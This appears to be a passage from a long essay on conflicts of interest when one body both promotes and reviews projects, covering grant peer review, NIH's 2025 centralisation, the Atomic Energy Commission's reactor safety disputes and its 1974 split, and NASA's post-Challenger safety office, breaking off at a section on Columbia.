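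Excluding reviewers who are too close to a proposal is the bluntest remedy, and it depends on knowing who they are. The American Institute of Biological Sciences, in *Study investigates conflict of interest in biomedical research proposals* (2015), reported on panels that had judged 282 biomedical applications. Reviewers declared 35% of the conflicts themselves, and the managers who ran the panels found the other 65%. Managers may have found some of these before reviewers had a chance to declare them. Even so, the result suggests that an agency relying on disclosure alone would miss many conflicts, and that it helps if whoever runs the panel isn't competing for the money.

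### When closeness makes reviewers harsher

Reviewers who know a field well aren't always kinder to it. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment inside a real competition for research ideas on hormone-related diseases at a US medical school. The competition attracted 150 short proposals. The 12 best won $2,500 each and a better chance at a later $1 million round of grants.

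The researchers recruited 142 of the school's scientists as evaluators, only some of whom worked on these diseases. Each evaluator scored 15 randomly assigned proposals, for a total of 2,130 scores. No evaluator knew who had written a proposal or who else was judging it. The researchers measured how close an evaluator was to a proposal by comparing the proposal's standard medical keywords with those of the evaluator's own publications.

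Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals near their own expertise. Those who had never published on the diseases scored proposals 0.37 points higher, on a 10-point scale, than those who had. On the keyword measure, evaluators whose expertise was furthest from a proposal scored it about one point higher than those whose expertise was closest. Proposals were assigned to evaluators at random, so differences in proposal quality can't explain the gap.

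The researchers found no sign that evaluators marked down proposals close to their own work to hold back competitors. Threatened evaluators should have been especially hard on proposals that were both close to their work and very new, but these evaluators were not. Scores fell steadily as proposals got closer, with no sudden drop for direct competitors. The pattern held for almost all the evaluators and didn't vary with seniority or sex. The researchers concluded that experts notice more problems, because an idea's flaws are harder for non-experts to see than its promise.

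I think this explanation is more likely, but the experiment can't show that the harsher scores were right, because nobody knew how good the proposals were. Close experts may have been accurate and the others too generous, or the experts may have given too much weight to small flaws.

This study and Li's measured different things, though their results look opposite. Li's reviewers knew who the applicants were and discussed them in a meeting, and she counted reviewers as close to an applicant if they had cited that person. Boudreau and colleagues hid the names and measured closeness by subject. Familiarity with a subject may make reviewers stricter, while familiarity with a person may make them kinder. A coordinator inside an agency would be open to both effects. He might mark down a rival's project because he understands its weaknesses, and forgive the same weaknesses in a project whose leader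 he hired.

Reviewers' harshness toward proposals close to their own field also distorts rankings. If specialists judge one proposal and generalists judge another, the first may lose by a point only because of who read it. In the experiment, ranking proposals by the scores of their closest evaluators, instead of by the average of all evaluators, moved a proposal by about 32 places out of 150. The researchers suggested correcting scores statistically for the reviewer's severity and distance from the subject. An agency could at least give each proposal a similar mix of specialists and outsiders.

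Both specialists and outsiders may struggle with unusual ideas. The researchers measured novelty by counting how many pairs of a proposal's keywords had never appeared together in the medical literature. The most novel proposals got lower scores, and not only from evaluators in distant fields. A neutral office might therefore also reject an original project that the rival laboratory had turned down.

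Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, reviewed 52 experiments on peer review and concluded that evaluations depend mainly on who the reviewers are and what they know. Several journals, for instance, have tested adding a specialist to the usual reviewers. In a trial at a Spanish medical journal, papers started with an average reporting-quality score of about 84 and improved by 5.5 points more if a statistician also reviewed them. At three BMJ Group journals, editors were 13.8 percentage points more likely to reject a paper after its first review if the journal had tried to add a librarian who knew how to check literature searches.

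These trials added a reviewer without replacing anyone, so some of the effect may come from having one more reader. But they suggest that an agency can avoid the worst of the trade-off between insiders and outsiders by hearing from both and letting neither make the final decision.

Boudreau also found that peer review is better at weeding out bad work than at ranking good work. In the invented budget, all four projects are decent and only a few points separate them. Reviewers are least reliable when projects are this close, and an insider can then most easily sway the decision without anyone being able to show that he was wrong.

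### The 2025 centralisation

NIH announced on 6 March 2025 that it would move the institutes' panels into its Center for Scientific Review. Reed lists the aims as lower costs, more consistent review, and wider competition between applications to find the most innovative ideas. According to AACOM's *NIH Plans Overhaul of Peer-Review Process* (2025), NIH also wanted to reduce reputational bias, the tendency to favour well-known scientists and universities.

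AABB reported that NIH expected to save more than $65 million a year. NIH had some evidence for the savings, since each application cost much less to review at the centre than at any of the institutes. NIH also reported that all 24 review offices followed the same policy but differed a lot in local practices, so an applicant's chances could have depended partly on which office handled the application.

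The argument that centralising review would reduce bias was weaker. Moving a panel to another office doesn't hide a famous applicant's name, and the panel still consists of scientists from the field. An institute has a conflict of interest when it influences the panels that judge responses to its own calls, and centralisation removes that influence. But this conflict affected only some of the 23% of applications that the institutes reviewed.

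For the same reason, the move probably gave up less knowledge than excluding close reviewers would have. Specialists could still review, but the move risked losing staff who knew a field well enough to choose the right specialists. Axios reported that as many as 300 review jobs at the institutes could disappear, that NIH's memo did not explain where the savings would come from, and that people feared more layoffs and political influence over science. *The Quiet Attack On Science*, 27 UNIHTED's critical account of the changes at NIH, stresses how much expertise the staff need to organise panels with more than 25,000 volunteer reviewers.

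People worry about political influence partly because NIH's reviews are now concentrated in one office. With 24 review offices, someone who wanted to interfere with all of the reviews would have had to pressure 24 groups of staff, but now they would need to pressure only one. A single office may be more independent of the institutes, but the people who run NIH may also have more influence over it.

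The centre took over in less than three months. According to NIH's *Notice to Applicants of Adjustments to Achieve Consistency in Peer Review Contacts*, it handled all of the agency's peer review starting with the applications that went to advisory councils in August and October. The early results mostly concern workload and delays. NIH (2026) reported in May that reviews for the January councils had run about two and a half months late, and those for the next round about one month late. NIH appears to blame the government shutdown, and the shrinking delay fits that explanation. It also reported 423 review meetings in January alone.

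It will be hard to find out whether the change made review fairer. NIH extended a new, simpler scoring system to all the relevant applications in the same round that it centralised review, and the shutdown followed soon afterwards. If well-known universities now win fewer grants, any of the three could be responsible. A better test would compare how scores changed for applications to institutes' own calls and for ordinary R01s, which the centre already reviewed before 2025. If the institutes had been reviewing applications to their own calls leniently, those scores should have worsened relative to the R01 scores.

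### Why open partisans might be useful

The economists Dewatripont and Tirole argued in *Advocates* (1999) that open partisans can be more useful than a neutral investigator because they have better reasons to look for evidence.

Suppose a director can fund either of two laboratories' plans for a new sensor or split the money between them. There may be a strong argument for each plan, but finding either argument takes weeks of work that the director can't observe. If only one argument turns up, he will fund the plan it supports. He will split the money if neither turns up, or if both do, because the two arguments cancel out.

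Suppose a decision-maker hires one neutral investigator to look for arguments for two rival plans, and can tie her pay only to his eventual decision. He splits the money between the plans if she finds an argument for each, but also if she does no work and reports nothing. If he pays her well for a split, he rewards her even when she has done nothing. If he pays her badly for it, she may have good reason to stop looking once she has found an argument for one plan, because finding one for the other would lower her pay.

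Appointing an advocate for each laboratory mostly solves the problem, because each advocate earns more when the decision moves towards his own side. An advocate who finds a strong argument can win outright if the other has found nothing, or turn a defeat into a split if the other has found one too. Both therefore have a reason to search, and the director hears a case for each laboratory without needing either advocate to be fair.

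A later paper, *Partisan Advocates*, extends the argument to contracts that also reward the information itself. It finds that partisans are cheaper to hire than impartial agents, especially when each argues for one side. This makes sense because someone who already wants his project to win needs less payment to look for reasons to support it, and research offices already employ many such people.

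The argument holds only if the director can check what he hears, because otherwise the advocates will compete by exaggerating. It also requires that the two sides have comparable time, money and access, and that the judge belong to neither side. The CIA's Technical Services Division said it lacked such a judge.

Concealment is a more serious difficulty. An advocate who discovers that his own sensor fails in cold weather has no reason to mention it. The director must rely on the rival to find out, and the rival may never have access to the sensor. A neutral investigator might also hide things out of laziness or fear, but she has less reason to hide the sensor's failure. So advocacy works best for facts that both sides can reach, such as published results, prices and the needs of users, and works badly for the private test results that often matter most.

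Even when it works, advocacy has drawbacks. The director has to pay for two searches, and some of their findings will only cancel out. He could have the advocates search one after the other and skip the second search if the first settles the matter, but the decision would then take longer. In safety review, there is often only one advocate, because no colleague loses money when an experiment is approved. Unless the organisation assigns someone to argue the other side, there may be nobody collecting evidence that an experiment is dangerous.

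A grant competition is closer to what Dewatripont and Tirole had in mind. Applicants argue for their own projects, and a panel compares them. Li's close reviewers complicate this, because they are partly judges and partly advocates. The American Economic Association quotes her on what a funder would like to tell them: "we want all your information but we don't want your conflicts of interest". One way to get closer to that is to let a specialist speak about a project but not vote on it, although the specialist might still persuade the people who do vote.

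### Canada splits its research council

Canada addressed this problem by changing how its research bodies were organized. Its National Research Council (not the American body of the same name) ran government laboratories and also funded research at universities. The council's leaders therefore had to look after their own scientists while deciding how to support scientists elsewhere, some of whom did similar work.

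In 1969, a study group under John Macdonald, a former university president, recommended separating the support of university research from the running of the laboratories. Even if the council's leaders acted in good faith, they might favor the laboratories when money was short, because they would know which of their own staff a cut would hurt, while most of them would not know the university scientists who missed out on grants.

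In 1978, the university grants moved to a new body, the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council, which had no laboratories of its own to protect. The split probably caused little loss of knowledge, because university scientists could go on judging each other's proposals. It also allowed one council to argue to the government for the laboratories and the other for the universities, while ministers, who ran neither, could choose between them.

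It is much harder to say whether the universities' proposals got a fairer hearing. The favouritism that critics feared would have appeared mainly in the split of money between laboratories and grants, which governments change for many reasons. If university funding rose after 1978, the old council may have been holding it back, or the new one may have lobbied better. Li could separate bias from knowledge because she had scores, reviewers' names and later publications for both funded and rejected applications. A similar test in Canada would need records of the projects that the old council turned down in favour of work in its own laboratories.

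## What happened when one agency promoted nuclear reactors and judged their safety?

From 1954 until Congress broke up the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1974, its five commissioners both encouraged companies to build nuclear power plants and decided whether the plants were safe enough. They gradually separated the safety reviewers from the staff who developed reactors. But the developers kept control of safety research, so the reviewers often had to judge reactors without the evidence they had asked for.

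### Two jobs under one law

Mazuzan and Walker (1984) explain in *Controlling the Atom* that Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 mainly to make nuclear weapons, with peaceful uses second. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build reactors and required the AEC both to encourage them and to protect the public from radiation. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History*, the AEC tried to protect the public without imposing rules so strict that they would hold back the industry.

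Walker (1992), in *Containing the Atom*, mentions several respectable reasons for giving one agency both jobs: knowledge of the technology was limited, nuclear scientists and engineers were scarce, and two agencies were likely to quarrel. Walker was the historian of the regulator that eventually replaced the AEC. The regulator gave him all the relevant documents and, he says, complete independence, but he may still have had some sympathy for the regulatory staff.

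An early case showed how the two jobs could conflict. In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. Fast breeders make more nuclear fuel than they use, and engineers had much less experience with them than with ordinary reactors. The AEC's outside safety advisers concluded that they had too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. While the AEC was still considering the application, its chairman told Congress he planned to attend the groundbreaking ceremony.

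The commissioners granted the construction permit by three votes to one, on condition that the company resolve the safety questions before it ran the reactor. According to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999* (Walker, 2000), one commissioner explained that waiting for reasonable assurance "might delay a very important program". The permit did not put anyone near the plant in immediate danger, but it made it harder for the AEC to refuse later, because rejecting a finished plant costs its owners far more than rejecting a design.

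### What each separation left joined

Congress and the AEC responded to such worries with several partial separations.

| Year | Change | What stayed joined |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | An outside Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had to review every plant application, and the AEC had to publish its advice | The commissioners appointed the members and could reject their advice |
| 1961 | The director of regulation stopped reporting to the general manager, who ran the AEC's day-to-day operations | He reported to the commissioners, who were also responsible for promotion |
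| 1962 | Boards with a majority of outside experts began to hold the public hearings on construction permits | The commissioners chose each board and could overrule it |
| 1963 | The regulatory staff moved to a building eighteen miles from headquarters | The developers still ran the safety research |

The director of regulation, Harold Price, told Congress, "I work for the Commission and I work under their policy guidance." His new reporting line protected him from the general manager, who might have cared more about building reactors than checking them, but not from the commissioners. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman for most of the 1960s, estimated in 1967 that the commissioners spent about a sixth of their time on regulation.

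The AEC moved its regulators to another building more because it was short of space than on principle. Walker adds that other AEC offices saw an advantage in keeping the regulators isolated, few and overworked, since an overzealous regulator could interfere with their programmes. The regulatory staff grew from 339 people in 1964 to 540 in 1971, in an agency of about 7,000. Housing reviewers separately can therefore weaken them as well as protect them, if it also keeps them out of the agency's budget discussions.

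The advisory committee was the most independent of these bodies. Its fifteen part-time members came mostly from universities, national laboratories and other research institutions, and nobody employed by the nuclear industry could join. They elected their own chairman, set their own agenda, and sometimes took a more cautious view than the regulatory staff. But they had no laboratory, so if they thought the AEC needed an experiment before it could trust a design, they had to ask the AEC to pay for it.

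### Who chose the safety research

That request went to Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's Division of Reactor Development and Technology. His main task was to get better reactors built, above all the breeder, which the commissioners and their overseers in Congress badly wanted. He also ran the AEC's research on reactor safety. However sceptically the regulatory staff examined an application, they depended on a proponent for much of the evidence. The CIA's Technical Services Division had similarly relied on a rival office for research.

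The evidence mattered more as reactors grew. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, and if a pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the fuel can melt. In the small early plants, experts were confident that the surrounding containment building would hold even if the fuel melted. By 1967 an AEC task force had acknowledged that in the larger plants molten fuel might breach the containment. Safety therefore depended heavily on the emergency core cooling system, which floods the core with fresh water after a leak.

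The regulatory staff and the advisory committee both wanted a study of designs that could survive a meltdown even if the emergency cooling failed. According to Walker, Shaw and his staff ignored their appeals. The regulatory staff also complained that they did not always receive the costs and schedules they needed to say which research projects should come first. A joint steering committee set up in 1965 did not end these disputes.

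Shaw's superior, George Kavanagh, thought such friction was normal. He told Congress that a researcher is disappointed when the regulator still has questions after an expensive experiment, and the regulator is disappointed that the researcher takes so long and doesn't fully answer them. He was surely right that separating the two offices would not have made them agree. But under the AEC's arrangement, the researchers' side decided which experiments to pay for.

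The biggest experiment, the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), used a small reactor in Idaho. Researchers planned to cut off its cooling water and see whether the emergency system worked. In 1967 they expected to run the final nuclear tests in 1972, but by early 1970 Shaw's division had postponed them to late 1974. Meanwhile, utilities were ordering dozens of plants with emergency cooling systems that nobody had tested in a real reactor accident.

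Shaw was not responsible for all of the delay. The contractor, Phillips Petroleum, managed the project badly, and Shaw himself complained about it. In 1967 the AEC changed LOFT's purpose from studying an uncontrolled accident to testing emergency cooling. Both Shaw's division and the regulatory staff thought this essential, but the redesign brought construction almost to a halt for two years. Shaw also insisted on strict quality standards for the test reactor. Phillips thought these pointless in a reactor built to have an accident, but Shaw did not want a faulty part to spoil the results.

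The budget is clearer evidence of the conflict. The AEC's annual spending on safety research for light-water reactors, the ordinary type that utilities were buying, fell from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971. Over the same period Shaw increased funding for breeder safety, which received $7 million in the 1970 budget year. He was still funding safety research, but money had moved from reactors that would soon stand near cities to one that the AEC hoped to build.

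The commissioners supported this choice. Walker thinks even loud protests from the regulatory staff would have failed, because Shaw would have moved the money back only if the commissioners ordered him to. Replacing Shaw with someone more interested in ordinary reactors might have helped a little, but the commissioners' priorities would have been the same.

The AEC's two roles also weakened its case for White House funding of safety research. Budget officials asked why it needed more research when it was already licensing reactors as safe. The AEC replied that it had granted mostly construction permits and that many questions remained open. An agency that only reviewed reactors could have given that answer more comfortably, because it would not also have been telling utilities that nuclear power was ready to buy.

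### The doubt about emergency cooling

In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small model reactor. Its electrically heated core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90% of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core.

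The model differed from a real reactor in ways that made this more likely. For example, it had a single cooling loop, while commercial reactors had two to four, so the emergency water had fewer routes to the core. The researchers had shown that the computer programs used to predict how emergency cooling would work missed something important, but not that real systems would fail. The AEC relied on such programs because it lacked full-scale tests.

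Scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory had found another problem. Uranium fuel sits in thin metal tubes, which can swell in the heat of an accident and block the water's path. Industry experiments had indicated that the tubes would swell by no more than 60%, but the Oak Ridge scientists found that the swelling could exceed 100%. The tubes can also become brittle and shatter, so that the core collapses into a mass that water can't get through. Manufacturers said this would not happen below 2,700 degrees Fahrenheit, but the Oak Ridge scientists found significant brittleness after two minutes at 2,500 degrees, or 35 minutes at 1,950.

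Price gave the question to a task force under Stephen Hanauer, his technical adviser. Hanauer found that eight of the twelve researchers on LOFT's supporting experiments in Idaho were about to lose their jobs for lack of money. Technicians had already taken the test model apart to build a better one, and there was no money to put it back together. Hanauer asked one of Shaw's deputies, "Where else are we in trouble and don't know it?" The deputy mentioned the fuel tubes.

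The AEC tried to keep the tests quiet, at first even from its overseers in Congress. The *Washington Post* reported them in May 1971. In June, before Hanauer's group had finished its technical report, the commissioners issued interim rules. Fuel tubes were not allowed to exceed 2,300 degrees in an accident, and manufacturers had to assume that any emergency water injected during the first rush of escaping coolant would be lost. A few plants would have to cut power, some by 2% and two reactors in Florida by an estimated 7% or 8%.

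The regulatory staff believed that the rules left a reasonable margin of safety, Shaw thought them too cautious, and the advisory committee accepted them as a temporary measure. But Walker concludes that the AEC hurried mainly for political reasons. Congress was about to hold hearings on slow licensing, some regions were short of electricity, and President Nixon had just endorsed the breeder reactor. The AEC could have waited for more tests if the only question had been technical.

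### The hearings of 1972-73

Local groups were already using the Idaho tests to challenge individual plants, so the AEC held one national hearing on the interim rules, hoping to stop the same argument from coming up in every licensing case. The hearing began in January 1972, took up 135 days over a year and a half, and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript.

The case against the rules came mainly from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Daniel Ford, a young economist, and Henry Kendall, a physicist who had begun with little knowledge of reactor engineering, led the group in the dispute. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* is openly on their side, but it quotes enough of the hearing record that its main points are hard to dismiss as partisan.

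Many of the AEC's specialists shared the critics' doubts. Morris Rosen, who led a technical branch of the regulatory staff, and his deputy Robert Colmar had warned the task force before the rules came out that nobody could predict the systems' performance well enough to base licences on it. At the hearing, Colmar called the rules "a triumph of hope over reason". Norman Lauben, a member of the task force, testified that a 20% error in one variable could mean that approved cooling systems would fail to prevent a meltdown. Other witnesses thought the measurements could be off by that much. Hanauer did not share Lauben's view that the rules were too lax, but conceded that Lauben understood this part of the problem better than he did.

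P. L. Rittenhouse, whose work on fuel tubes at Oak Ridge had lost its Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) funding in June 1971, read out the names of 28 people in the AEC and its laboratories who he said shared his concerns. One was William Cottrell, the head of Oak Ridge's safety programme, who had written to AEC headquarters that his group was not certain the rules would ensure effective cooling. One of Cottrell's superiors had then asked for the letter back, saying it was a draft, but later testimony contradicted that claim.

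Shaw also controlled what researchers could publish. Curtis Haire, who managed safety research for the contractor in Idaho, testified that his laboratory sent its reports to Shaw's division before publication and had been virtually forced to remove any discussion of what the failed tests meant for real cooling systems. When asked whether this was censorship, Shaw more or less accepted the word but argued that reports should contain facts rather than speculation. Haire believed that the division wanted the changes to avoid spending time on questions from the public, not because of technical disagreement.

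Rosen was moved to an advisory post just as the hearing opened, and Haire lost his job as safety manager after testifying. Rosen said he had to regard his new post as a promotion, and officials denied that anyone had punished Haire. Whatever the reasons for these changes, other employees could conclude that dissent would hurt their careers. One of the AEC's lawyers accidentally gave Ford a list of hints for the agency's witnesses, which included "Never disagree with established policy."

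So the AEC had plenty of people who knew enough to review the cooling systems, but they had trouble getting their doubts to the people who decided, and outsiders had to make those doubts public. This fits Dewatripont and Tirole's argument that someone who openly takes one side has good reason to search for evidence. But Ford and Kendall depended on leaks and internal memos, many of which the AEC released only after the threat of a lawsuit. The critics had no power to summon witnesses, the AEC appointed the hearing board, and the commissioners would make the final decision about their own rules.

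In autumn 1972, without waiting for that decision, the AEC told local licensing boards to set the cooling question aside and proceed with licensing seventeen new plants, which it said were safe enough and badly needed. Kendall concluded that the national hearing had mainly served to keep the problem out of the local hearings.

On 28 December 1973 the commissioners issued the final rule, which largely followed the regulatory staff's proposal. It lowered the maximum temperature of the fuel tubes from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees and filled some gaps in the interim version. All the reactor manufacturers except General Electric had asked for weaker rules, while the critics argued that there was still no basis for licensing these reactors at all. Kendall called the staff's changes largely cosmetic, and Walker calls the revisions small but important. They can both be right, because a lower limit makes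 a meltdown less likely if the computer programs are roughly accurate, but it isn't evidence of their accuracy.

LOFT ran its first loss-of-coolant test with a nuclear core in December 1978. The emergency water cooled the core better than predicted. This result supported the regulatory staff's confidence in the basic designs more than it supported the critics' worst fears. But the AEC had already licensed a generation of reactors by then.

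### The split of 1974

The AEC made one more partial separation before it was abolished. In May 1973 its new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, moved safety research on ordinary reactors from Shaw to Herbert Kouts, a former chairman of the advisory committee. Shaw left soon afterwards. Unlike Shaw, Kouts could choose experiments without also being responsible for building a breeder reactor, though he still answered to commissioners who were.

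Critics compared the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse and wanted regulation completely separated from promotion. President Nixon wanted a separate agency for a different reason. After the Arab oil embargo, he asked Congress for one that could concentrate on licensing nuclear plants, and presumably license them faster. In 1974, Congress assigned research and development to a new energy agency, which soon became part of the Department of Energy, and civilian regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975.

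The law also gave the NRC its own Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research. If the regulatory staff doubted a cooling system, their agency could now pay for a study without asking the people who developed reactors, which was probably the most practical gain from the split. But the NRC still hired national laboratories that belonged to the energy agency, so many of the scientists doing its research got most of their income from the agency that promoted reactors. They were in a better position than Haire, because they now had a second government customer who wanted to hear about problems, but they could still worry about offending the first.

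### Did review get better?

The first big test came on 28 March 1979 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The emergency cooling came on as designed, but the operators misread the signs and cut it to a trickle. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and very little radioactivity got out.

The Three Mile Island accident gave some support to both sides of the earlier dispute. The emergency cooling worked once the operators let it run, and containment survived a severe meltdown. But the AEC and then the NRC had assumed that the most likely cause of such an accident was a break in a large pipe. Critics and reviewers had argued for years about what would happen after that break, and had given much less attention to a small fault made worse by human error, which is what occurred. Separating reviewers from proponents does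 not help much if both groups focus on the same kind of accident.

In September 1977 a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators also reduced the emergency water. The reactor was running at low power, and the operators understood the problem in time. Walker notes that information from such malfunctions had never been put together or passed on. The NRC had been independent for more than two years by then, so it could not blame a reactor development division for its failure to learn from Davis-Besse.

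President Carter's commission on the accident, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, examined the NRC as well as the plant's owner. It found that some of the AEC's old promotional attitude still influenced the regulator, and doubted that the NRC as then organised could keep nuclear plants acceptably safe. This is plausible, since the NRC had inherited much of the AEC's regulatory staff and rules, and Congress could not immediately change what the staff had learned to regard as a serious risk by moving them to a new agency.

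The split may have achieved something. Nobody can know how a surviving AEC would have handled the same years, and a single accident is a poor measure of a regulator. The NRC's response to the accident looks different from the AEC's response in 1972. The NRC suspended new operating licences until February 1980, tightened operator training, stationed at least two inspectors at every plant, and set up an office to study what went wrong at working reactors. The AEC had kept licensing reactors during its hearing. Part of the difference must come from the severity of the accident, because the NRC was responding to a reactor core that had half melted and the AEC to a failed test on a nine-inch model.

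### Too slow, or too close to the industry

A separate regulator, like any safety reviewer with no stake in a project, may refuse too often or take too long. People will blame it if it approves a reactor that later melts down, but if it delays a good one for ten years, the people who lose out may never know they could have had cheaper or cleaner electricity. An agency with both jobs would at least feel some pressure to approve reactors.

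The history only partly supports this argument. Companies complained about delays well before the split, and one utility executive compared the review process to the Spanish Inquisition. Between 1965 and 1970 the regulatory staff grew by about half while its workload grew by about 600%, and the average time to review a construction permit rose from about a year to more than eighteen months. Later, two of the worst delays, at Shoreham in New York and Seabrook in New Hampshire, came largely from state governments that refused to help plan evacuations. Joining promotion and regulation again would not have cleared the backlog or made the states cooperate.

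The opposite complaint is that a regulator dealing with the same companies every day comes to see things their way. Davis-Besse is again an example. In late 2001 the NRC's staff suspected cracks in parts on top of the reactor and wanted the plant to shut down for inspection by the end of December, but they agreed to let it run until mid-February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the staff had allowed the delay largely to save the owner money. The agency's chairman disputed that conclusion.

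The same regulator can easily be too slow in one case and too lenient in another. Delaying a new design holds back income a company has not started to earn, but closing a working plant costs its owner money every day, and the owner will object. Reviewers who work for a separate agency still hear mostly from the companies they regulate and depend on politicians for their budget. In *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues trace five decades of attempts to reform the NRC, including what they call its "near-death experience" in the 1990s, when senators threatened it with deep cuts.

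### The orders of 2025

Congress and the president have recently given more weight to the worry about slowness. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to overhaul its rules and decide applications for new reactors within eighteen months. The order also told the agency to cut the advisory committee's work to the legal minimum.

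The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) describes the aim as making the NRC faster, more efficient and more consistent, as part of an effort to build more reactors. These goals do not require worse reviews. But a deadline can force an agency to drop either pointless questions or difficult ones, and an applicant will see the same time saved either way.

Another order signed the same day was a bigger step back towards the AEC's arrangement. It told the Department of Energy, whose job includes promoting nuclear power, to approve at least three test reactors outside its national laboratories, with the goal that all three would sustain a chain reaction by 4 July 2026. In August 2025 the department selected eleven projects from ten companies. These reactors need the department's authorisation but not an NRC licence, so different parts of one organisation again promote reactors and judge their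 safety.

The department had long experience approving reactors at its own sites. Test reactors are usually much smaller than power plants, and LOFT's history shows the harm in waiting too long for an experiment. But a public target date pressures reviewers before they have seen the evidence, much as the AEC chairman's plans for a groundbreaking ceremony did in 1956.

The department's reviews may also affect the safety of commercial reactors. Executive Order 14300 requires the NRC to create a faster approval route for designs that the Department of Energy or the military has tested, and not to revisit risks that they have already addressed. If the department misses a weakness in a test reactor, the NRC may therefore have less chance to catch it before a company sells the design.

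Longstreth and colleagues describe the NRC as still carrying out the changes in mid-2026. Serious reactor accidents are too rare for a year or two of experience to show whether the new arrangements are more dangerous. It would be more informative to compare the problems the department found in each design with those NRC reviewers find when they examine the same design independently, but the faster route discourages that second review.

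## Is a separate safety office enough if the programme pays for it?

A separate safety office was not enough at NASA. After losing the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, the agency created a safety office whose head reported to the administrator, NASA's top official. But most of the money for safety work on the shuttle still came from the shuttle programme, which could also waive technical requirements for itself. When a piece of foam damaged Columbia's wing in 2003, the safety staff did not insist that anyone look at the damage. Money was only part of the reason, because NASA's head of safety did not work for the shuttle programme and still left the decision to its managers.

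### The office created after Challenger

A seal in one of Challenger's booster rockets failed, and the shuttle broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people aboard. NASA knew that these seals had eroded on earlier flights. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that a project manager had imposed launch restrictions because of the erosion and then waived them. The official who headed the flight readiness review knew nothing about it.

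The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident recommended a safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator. The shuttle's manager had described five communication breakdowns that preceded the launch, and the commission traced four of them to faults in the safety programme, such as safety staff missing from critical discussions. NASA created the office in July 1986 and brought in George Rodney from the aerospace company Martin Marietta to run it.

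The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compares what the commission wanted with what NASA had seventeen years later.

| What the commission recommended | What the board found |
|---|---|
| The head of safety reports to the administrator | He did |
| He has direct authority over safety throughout NASA | He set policy and gave advice, while the centres and programmes ran the safety work |
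| The office has enough staff for proper oversight | NASA had cut safety staff, and the shuttle's manager had a safety staff of one |
| The office is independent of NASA's programmes | The shuttle's safety staff depended largely on the shuttle programme for money |

NASA had therefore carried out the part of the recommendation most visible on an organisation chart. According to Spaceflight Now, the board concluded that the causes of the institutional failure behind Challenger "have not been fixed".

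### Who paid, and who reported to whom

In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that safety offices at NASA's centres got most of their funds from the activities they were supposed to oversee. It recommended central funding, which most of NASA's safety managers also seemed to want, but NASA never introduced it. In 1993 the National Research Council found the same problem at the Johnson Space Center.

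In practice, each programme bought safety services from a centre's safety office, and a programme with a smaller budget could buy less. Suppose a safety engineer at Johnson wanted to spend six months studying how foam breaks off the shuttle's fuel tank. His office would have needed the shuttle programme to pay for a study that might delay its own launches. The programme could have stopped the study by spending the money on something else, without threatening anyone or suppressing a report, and nobody would have known what the engineer might have found. The Atomic Energy Commission's reviewers had a similar difficulty when reactor developers controlled the safety research.

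Reviewers disagreed about whether NASA's safety organisation was independent. In 1996 the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress set up after three astronauts died in a fire in 1967, judged that the organisation remained independent of the people running NASA's operations. The panel mainly examined whether a large new contract had changed the reporting lines, so its judgement and the auditors' findings about money could both be right. But a review team in 1999 called the safety organisation insufficiently independent, and another group found in 2002 that NASA had no truly independent safety function with the authority to stop a critical part of a mission. That group suggested that three parties should each hold a "key" to a launch, one of them an independent safety organisation.

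The reporting lines were also less separate than they looked. At Johnson, one official headed the centre's shuttle safety division and was also the shuttle programme's safety manager. He advised the programme on safety, then ran a pre-launch safety review for headquarters. The board pointed out that he was supposed to assess his own activities independently. At the Kennedy Space Center, NASA had moved safety staff into the directorate that prepared shuttles for flight.

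### Who could waive the rules

The shuttle programme also controlled waivers, which are permissions to depart from a technical requirement. NASA kept a list of 4,222 component failures that could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. It had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, about three-quarters, and had left more than a third of those waivers unreviewed for ten years.

NASA granted waivers when it couldn't redesign or replace a part, and a spacecraft can't carry a backup for everything, so the large number of waivers doesn't by itself mean that NASA was reckless. But the programme that would have to delay a launch to fix a problem also decided whether it was acceptable to fly without fixing it.

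The programme's power to classify problems also mattered. In October 2002 foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Atlantis and dented one of the boosters. The programme did not class this as an "in-flight anomaly", so its rules did not require anyone to discuss the still unsolved problem at the readiness review for Columbia's last flight, and nobody did.

The headquarters safety office was separate from the programme, but its analysis made this worse. At the readiness review for the flight after Atlantis's, the office put the chance that foam would stay on the same part of the tank at 99%. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called the calculation a sleight of hand, because it left out three known foam losses on earlier flights and ignored flights without pictures. The board estimated that foam came off there on about 10% of flights, ten times the rate the safety office had implied.

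NASA's head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, questioned the programme's reasons for flying. The review then agreed to describe the foam more honestly, calling it an "accepted risk" instead of saying that it posed no danger, but NASA did not change the tank.

### The requests for pictures

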